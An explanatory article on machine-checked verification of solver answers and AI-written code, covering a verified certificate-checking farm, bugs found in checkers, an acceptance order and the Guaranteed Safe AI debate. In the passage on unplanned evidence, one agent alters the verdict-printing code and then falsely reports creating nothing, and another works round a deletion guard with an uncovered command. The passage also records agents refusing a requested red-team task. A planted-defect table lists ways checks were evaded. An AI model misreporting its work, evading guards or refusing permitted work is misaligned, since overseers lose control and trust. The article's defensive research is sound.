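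The farm accepts a solver's answer only with a certificate, such as an LRAT file, that a verified checker has approved. For each certificate format, the agents first wrote a specification and a checker in Isabelle and proved the checker sound. They then wrote a faster checker in Rust and verified it with Verus against a copy of the Isabelle specification. Only the format for bit-vectors (fixed-width binary numbers) and floating-point numbers has no Rust checker.

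A specification is frozen after review, and the farm's tools are supposed to stop the agents that implement it from changing it. Every product also comes with a trust manifest, which lists everything the proof leaves unchecked and the user still has to trust, such as an unproved assumption or the code that reads input files. A tool compares the list with the assumptions in the code and raises an alarm if they differ. The manifest is different from a provenance attestation, which records how someone built a program.

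The verification of the Rust checkers could be circular, because it was done with Verus, which relies on Z3, one of the solvers whose answers the farm is meant to check. The farm therefore used certificates from Z3 to check the answers Verus had relied on in that verification. This isn't circular, because a checker that doesn't depend on Verus also has to accept each certificate.

The farm certified all 3,726 solver answers in Philipp's test. It used two checkers for 3,710 of them and the single bit-vector checker for the other 16. About 95% of the answers came from verifying the three Rust checkers. Checking took about 22 minutes, slightly less than the original verification with Verus took.

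The farm also checks solvers for answer-set programming. The user describes a problem as a set of rules, and the solver searches for combinations of facts that satisfy them. Security analysts can use such a solver to look for attacks on a protocol, and "no answer set" then means that no attack exists within the limits of the search. Of 16,015 runs, 322 used options that the certificates don't support. Both checkers accepted the proofs from 15,662 of the remaining 15,693.

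A certificate is useful only if it covers the right formula. The farm therefore recomputes each formula from a late stage of Verus's translation and compares it with the one Z3 received. Four of six reviews of the comparison rules found serious faults, even though the agents' own tool had reported full success every time. In one case, two programs split the same text into words differently, so the farm certified a query it should have rejected.

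### Faults in other tools, and in the farm

Comparisons with the verified checkers and other references exposed soundness faults in three existing proof checkers and five solvers. One widely used checker, drat-trim, treated numbers with a leading zero as octal, so it read 010 as 8. Given the clauses "x<sub>8</sub>" and "not x<sub>10</sub>", with the 10 written as 010, it reported a contradiction where there was none. The solver clasp sometimes reported that a problem had no solution when it had two. Z3 had a similar fault in its reasoning about finite sets.

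The solver Sundance made a different mistake. It ignored commands that withdraw earlier assumptions, so it solved the wrong problem. Philipp's LRAT checker rightly accepted its proof, which was valid for the formula Sundance had solved. A checker therefore has to read the original problem itself instead of relying on the solver's version.

Philipp reported faults in five of the tools on November 18. Within three days, clasp's maintainers had fixed both faults in their tool, and Z3's maintainers had fixed two of the three reported in theirs and closed the third report without a fix. drat-trim's maintainers had not replied, and someone had already reported one of that tool's faults.

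He also attacked the farm itself by planting defects and counting how many got past its automatic checks:

| Planted defect | Attempts | Missed at first |
|---|---|---|
| False proof about a formula | 5 | 0 |
| Mismatch between program and formula | 39 | 0 |
| Change to a frozen specification | 3 | 2 |
| Hidden unproved assumption | 4 | 2 |
| Test that tests nothing | 7 | 7 |
| Change to the code that prints the verdict | 3 | 3 |

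The verified checkers weren't fooled, but the ordinary code around them had six gaps. For example, the tool that protected specifications blocked changes made in an editor but not those made with common shell commands. In another, a modified checker correctly rejected a false proof but then printed "verified". Philipp closed the gaps, and a second run stopped every planted defect. But he had written the fixes for those particular attacks, so the rerun doesn't show that new attacks would fail.

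Some of the evidence was unplanned. Philipp first asked AI agents to attack the farm on their own, but they refused or stopped. Before stopping, one changed the code that prints the verdict, but it reported that it had created nothing. Later, a guard blocked a cooperative agent from deleting a leftover file branch during cleanup. The agent then tried a lower-level command that the guard didn't cover, and another safeguard stopped it.

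The farm still trusts many components, including Isabelle's kernel, several compilers, and the first stages of Verus, which have three known soundness bugs. A person has to review about 5,100 lines of specifications, compared with about 132,000 lines of Isabelle and Rust that the agents wrote. The farm also trusts about 9,800 other lines that no person has read, mainly code that reads input, prints results and enforces the farm's rules. The enforcement tools run under the same user account as the agents, so an agent that tried to disable them might succeed.

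A specification can also permit sabotage. The theorem about the LRAT checker states that if the checker accepts a proof, the formula has no solution. A checker could satisfy this theorem while secretly sending its input to someone else or rejecting every valid proof that contains a certain number. Nearly all the agents used the same model, so those that reviewed a specification may have missed the same problems as those that wrote it.

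### More than 100 bugs in the eBPF verifier

In Anthropic's experiments with informal correctness proofs, researchers also applied the method to two checkers in everyday use. They found more than 100 bugs in Linux's eBPF verifier and several dozen type-safety issues in the Rust compiler, according to Help Net Security. One Rust bug let the compiler accept a program written entirely in safe Rust that accessed freed memory, which the borrowing rules exist to prevent. When Anthropic published its report, Rust's maintainers were still working on a patch for that bug, and Linux's maintainers had already patched the one eBPF bug that the report described in detail.

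The total of 100 bugs in the eBPF verifier doesn't show how many an attacker could use, because a bug may let an unsafe program into the operating system's kernel or only make the verifier reject a safe one. Most Linux distributions also let only administrators load eBPF programs. Still, 100 bugs are a lot for a component whose main job is to keep unsafe code out of the kernel.

Searches for bugs in these checkers will probably improve soon. In Anthropic's test on 21 known bugs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one by reviewing the code without hints, Claude Opus 4.5 found five and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Of the nine bugs that no model remembered from training, they found none, one and five, respectively.

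### Weak, or quick to repair?

This record could mean that checkers are weaker than their users believed. From July 22 to September 14, Lean's developers released fixes for eight soundness faults, including the one in the runtime. Each round of fixes dealt with new faults, so there is little sign that people had found them all.

The other reading is that these checkers are small enough to repair quickly when someone attacks them. The Collatz bug took an hour to fix, and Lean's developers have since added further defenses. For example, the kernel now checks the types of the rules it generates for new data types. All three September faults required deliberately constructed input, so they are very unlikely to have affected honest mathematicians.

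The second reading seems better supported for proof kernels. It fits the eBPF verifier and the Rust compiler less well, because both are much larger and change constantly, and developers may introduce new bugs as quickly as they fix old ones.

But anyone who runs a stranger's code has to expect deliberately constructed input. A consumer who had accepted a program on July 27 because of its Lean proof would still have had to check that proof again after the repair on July 28. This is possible if the consumer has kept the proof, and it usually takes much less work than finding the proof did.

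## What should be asked of AI-written code before it runs?

A team that takes code from an AI model can't examine every change closely, because the model may write more in a day than the team can read in a month. Suppose a team receives 1,000 changes a week, 1% of them are harmful, and reviewers catch 90% of the harmful ones. Ten harmful changes then arrive each week, and one gets through. If the model delivers 10,000 changes a week, 100 are harmful and ten get through. To get back to one a week, the reviewers would have to catch 99% of the harmful changes, with a tenth of the time for each change. If they kept their old pace and read 1,000 changes chosen at random, they would catch about nine harmful ones and miss about 91.

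A sound check doesn't weaken as the number of changes grows. Suppose 60% of the harmful changes contain a memory error, and the team switches to a language whose compiler rejects all of those. At 10,000 changes a week, 100 of them harmful, the compiler stops 60. If review still catches 90% of the other 40, four get through. At 100,000 changes a week, the compiler stops all 600 memory errors, but 40 harmful changes of other kinds get through. The team therefore needs several kinds of check, and it makes sense to start with automatic ones that take little effort.

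### An order of acceptance

| Step | Main cost | When a team can skip it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Record the model, its version, its instructions and the person who approved the result | Little, if the build service does it automatically | The code runs once, on data that nobody needs |
| 2. Allow only approved dependencies | Someone has to maintain the list, and developers have to wait for additions | The code uses only the language's standard library |
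| 3. Require a memory-safe language or a format that the host validates | Rewriting old code, and sometimes slower programs | A proof already establishes memory safety, as for seL4 |
| 4. Grant only the permissions the task needs | Time to work out the list, and failures when it is too short | The machine holds nothing valuable and has no network connection |
| 5. Demand proofs for a named core | Computing time, slower releases, and upkeep after changes | A fault would do little harm and the team could undo it |
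| 6. Have a person review the specification | Hours from someone who knows what the code is for | The property is a standard one that experts have already reviewed, such as memory safety |
| 7. Keep the power to revoke | Staff on call, an older version that still works, and a switch that a thief could misuse | Users need a guarantee that nobody can change the code |

Software can apply most of steps 1 to 4 to every change. Steps 5 and 6 take more work, so the team should reserve them for the part of the code where a fault would do the most damage. The reviewer should read the specification before the agent starts on the proof, and again if the agent asks to change the specification.

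Keeping the critical core small greatly reduces the work of proving it correct. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* estimates that proof effort grows with the square of the code's length. Based on seL4, a program of n lines would take 20 · (n/10,000)² person-years, which is 2,000 person-years for 100,000 lines but only about ten weeks for 1,000 lines. The estimate relies on a single project from before AI systems could write such proofs, so the absolute figures are probably far too high now. But if anything like the square law still holds, a team that can confine the critical work to 1,000 lines gains more than it would from a much better prover. Steps 3 and 4 help by keeping the other 99,000 lines from interfering with the core.

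The team also doesn't need a check that recognizes every safe program, which Rice's theorem rules out. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) extends such results to a gatekeeper that approves AI-written programs. Running a program can expose a violation of a rule that forbids an action. But if the rule is to answer every request eventually, the gatekeeper can't confirm every violation, because a program that hasn't answered yet may just be slow. A longer rulebook doesn't solve the problem, because any sound rulebook of n bits fails to certify some safe program of about n bits.

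Pérez-Acle also shows that a gatekeeper can instead use a checkable list that includes every program it must admit and none that it must refuse. It can admit or refuse any program that falls in neither group. A team can limit the programs it must admit by telling the model to write in a style that the checker can verify. Human programmers dislike rewriting a safe loop to satisfy a checker, but a model can do it in minutes, so a strict checker is less of a burden than it used to be.

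### A web-page script, an image decoder and a payment contract

How much a team should ask of AI-written code depends largely on how easily the team can withdraw it. For example, a model might write a script that sorts a table on a shop's website. JavaScript is memory-safe, and the browser's sandbox stops the script from accessing the visitor's files. But the script can read whatever the visitor types on the same page, so the shop should keep it off the payment page and limit which servers the page may contact. With these limits, the shop can skip a formal proof that the script is correct, because the most likely fault is a badly sorted table, and the shop can replace the script within minutes for everyone who reloads the page.

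An image decoder for a messaging app deserves more caution because any stranger can send it a file. It also needs very few permissions, since it only turns bytes into pixels. The team can require Rust without unsafe blocks, or compile the decoder to WebAssembly and give it no outside functions to call. Neither measure prevents crashes, but a proof like those from OSS-Verify could rule them out for every input up to a size limit.

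Proving that the decoder produces the right picture takes a much longer specification. Most teams can skip the proof and compare the decoder's output with an established decoder's on many test images, but a hospital that uses it for X-rays has a reason to pay for one. Withdrawing a faulty decoder is slow, and many older phones never get the update, so the team should check more before release.

The payment contract, which holds perhaps $50 million of customers' deposits, is the strictest case. It is short and almost every line can affect the money, so the whole contract is the core. Its specification should require that the contract never owes more than it holds and that no operation lowers the value of a customer's share. The specification should also list any outside signers the contract relies on, so reviewers can ask what happens if one of them signs a false message. Someone who knows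 what the customers were promised has to read the specification.

Anyone can call the contract, so the most useful permission is a limit on how much it pays out. With a limit of 2% a day, a theft that the team stops within a day costs at most $1 million. Stopping it requires a pause switch, but a thief who steals the switch's key can freeze everyone's money. A key that can replace the contract's code is even more dangerous, though requiring several people to approve its use lowers the risk. If the customers won't accept such a key, the team can't fix a mistake later and has to rely on the proof and the daily limit.

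### How an AI supplier differs from a human one

These steps would also suit code from an unknown human supplier, but some matter more when the supplier is an AI. A contractor who delivers malicious code risks a lawsuit, a criminal charge and the loss of future work, and none of these can happen to a model. The company that releases the code still answers to its customers. It may have a claim against the model's provider, but providers' terms usually limit such claims. In practice, responsibility often falls on whoever approved the change, so the record in step 1 should name that person.

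Copies of a model also tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose 100 companies each hire their own programmer, and each programmer independently has a 1% chance of leaving a certain flaw. On average one company has the flaw, and the chance that ten or more have it is below one in ten million. If all 100 use the same model and its copies always make the same choice, there is a 1% chance that every company has the flaw. The average is still one, but if the flaw is present, an attacker who finds it in one company's code could attack all 100.

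In practice, copies vary somewhat, so the risk lies between these two cases. Reviewers that are copies of one model also tend to miss the same faults. Adding a second model from another developer helps, and adding a different kind of check, such as a type checker, probably helps more.

A model may also have learned to satisfy the check itself, whereas a careless programmer doesn't try to hide mistakes from the reviewer. In Pérez-Acle's simulations, the programs that defeated a gatekeeper were not typical of the 2.2 million random programs, and the trouble came from programs designed to defeat it. A check's error rate may therefore be much higher on code from a model trained to pass it than on ordinary code.

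David Dalrymple argues in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that a proof kernel is much harder to exploit than a set of tests, because a proof has to cover every case. This is a good reason to prefer proofs as training feedback, although a model can still exploit a weak specification. A team that relies on tests can hide some of them from the agent, but if the agent sees the result after every attempt, it will gradually learn what the hidden tests check.

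### Proofs attached to an agent's actions

AI agents also pay invoices, delete files and answer questions, and there may be no finished program to check beforehand. Several papers from 2026 adapt proof-carrying code to these cases.

*Super-intelligence Survival Guide* (Avni, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) proposes proof-carrying output, in which an AI system returns an answer with a proof that the answer follows from the inputs under published rules. Avni and colleagues built examples for tax calculations, self-driving cars and online recommendations. If the tax is 20% of income above $10,000, the proof can show that someone who earned $50,000 owes $8,000, but not that the person really earned $50,000. The paper explicitly leaves false inputs and wrong rules out of scope.

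Their system also addresses accountability. Before acting on an answer, the user records a cryptographic commitment in a ledger that nobody can rewrite. The commitment covers the question, rules, answer, proof, time and version of the proof checker. The model still can't be sued, but an auditor can later establish what the user relied on, and the user can't deny having accepted the answer.

Gabbay (2026), in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, suggests that an agent should attach a certificate to each important action, showing that the action meets an agreed policy. The method turns the policy into arithmetic in which 0 means "true" and any positive number means "false". The statement "x equals y" becomes (x − y)², "and" becomes addition, and "or" becomes multiplication. Suppose a company lets its agent pay an amount a only if a equals the invoice total t, and either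 a is at most $1,000 or a manager has approved the payment (m = 1, otherwise m = 0). The policy becomes:

> (a − t)² + r · (m − 1)²

Here r is 0 if a is at most 1,000, and 1 otherwise. Paying $800 on an $800 invoice gives 0 even without approval. Paying $5,000 on a $5,000 invoice gives 0 with approval and 1 without it, in which case the bank would refuse the payment. The certificate proves that the result is 0 and can do so without revealing the invoice. But the invoice may be fake, and Gabbay stresses that a certificate doesn't show that the policy is right. Nobody has yet implemented the full scheme.

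In a small experiment reported in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026), a model proposed actions on a set of test files, and a program checked by Lean allowed only those that met written conditions. The program blocked 67% of the planted unsafe actions, short of the 95% target, while a list of forbidden patterns blocked 28%. The program didn't block any legitimate deletions. Koomullil, who works for a company in this field, attributes the misses to gaps in the conditions. The result fits what happened with Balancer, where the proofs were correct but the properties were too weak.

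### Guaranteed safe AI and its critics

All of these proofs concern programs or rules that someone has written down exactly. A claim that an AI system won't help anyone make a biological weapon also depends on people, laboratories and biology. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending proofs to claims about the world. In its framework, the AI system doesn't act directly. A world model describes what could follow from the system's output, a safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier checks that the output meets the specification according to the model.

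Suppose an AI system heats a water tank that must never exceed 50 degrees. In the world model, the temperature rises by 1 to 3 degrees per minute of heating and never rises with the heater off. If the system may heat for another minute only when the water is at 47 degrees or below, the verifier can prove that the tank stays within the limit, because 47 + 3 is 50. But if a broken heater adds 5 degrees in a minute, the water can reach 52 degrees even though the proof contains no mistake.

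Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that nobody has an adequate world model for the most serious dangers. To predict whether a new virus would harm people, Dickson says, researchers would have to simulate a human body for years, but one of the most advanced simulations of 2022 covered a single, unusually simple cell for 20 minutes. Proofs about software also don't address other causes of failure. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one estimate software accounts for about 20% of the risk, so perfect software would reduce the failures from about 50 in 100 to 40.

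Dickson also doubts that anyone could measure the starting conditions. Even a perfect model of the body would need detailed data about a particular body, and mapping one-millionth of a human brain produced 1.4 petabytes. Another objection is that users can't confirm that a proof describes the machine in front of them or the chatbot they are connected to. Proof-carrying code avoids that problem because the host uses the code it is about to run to work out what must be proved.

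Supporters have replied to most of this. According to *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a world model has to be sound but doesn't have to be precise. The tank's model, for instance, doesn't predict the exact temperature or need data about individual water molecules. A guarantee can also be a limit on probability, such as at most a 1% chance of overheating. Martinez Suñe makes the same point against Dickson, who had assumed supporters were promising a failure rate of zero. A comment on Dickson's essay adds that the proposal for DNA synthesizers only required the machine to be unable to make certain known pathogens, which is narrower than predicting every possible harm.

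In case the model is wrong, supporters propose a monitor that compares the model's predictions with what happens and switches to a simple backup controller if they differ. In the tank example, the monitor would detect the broken heater only after the water had reached 52 degrees. A lower threshold of 45 degrees would have left enough margin.

One critic, commenting on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, called the idea of useful sound approximations "risible" and said that monitoring would be pointless if anyone really believed the guarantee. The second point is unconvincing because every proof depends on assumptions, and it is sensible to monitor whether they hold. Another commenter raised a harder problem by asking how anyone would build a sound model of human psychology. A model that covered every way people might react to a message would include some terrible reactions to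 almost any message, so the verifier would have to block nearly everything. The supporters' replies therefore work for equipment with known physical limits, but not for persuasion, and probably not for unfamiliar biology.

Events since then have mostly favored the narrower use of proofs. Safeguarded AI, a £59 million program at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), originally aimed to build a gatekeeper for AI systems. In November 2025, ARIA explained that it had canceled the £18 million machine-learning part because Dalrymple, then the program's director, expected ordinary frontier models to gain the necessary skills anyway. ARIA later dropped a planned round of projects on physical systems. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, rapid progress had disproved its hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available.

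The program, which ends in 2027, now concentrates on cybersecurity. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, judges in the program's May 2026 thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, that early international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. Ammann also lists one of Dickson's objections as an open problem, namely how outsiders can know that a proof is about the system they are using. ARIA is inviting teams to build security software with machine-checked proofs in eight-week cycles, while a separate team attacks the results.

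Dickson expected AI to help with proofs sooner than with models of the world, and so far that looks right. AI systems have written proofs for more than a hundred software libraries, but nothing comparable exists for how an AI system behaves among people. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) said that world models with formal guarantees "remain challenging to construct", and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* still lists them as a research topic. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rated the feasibility of provably safe AI as medium and estimated it would take 3 to 15 years.
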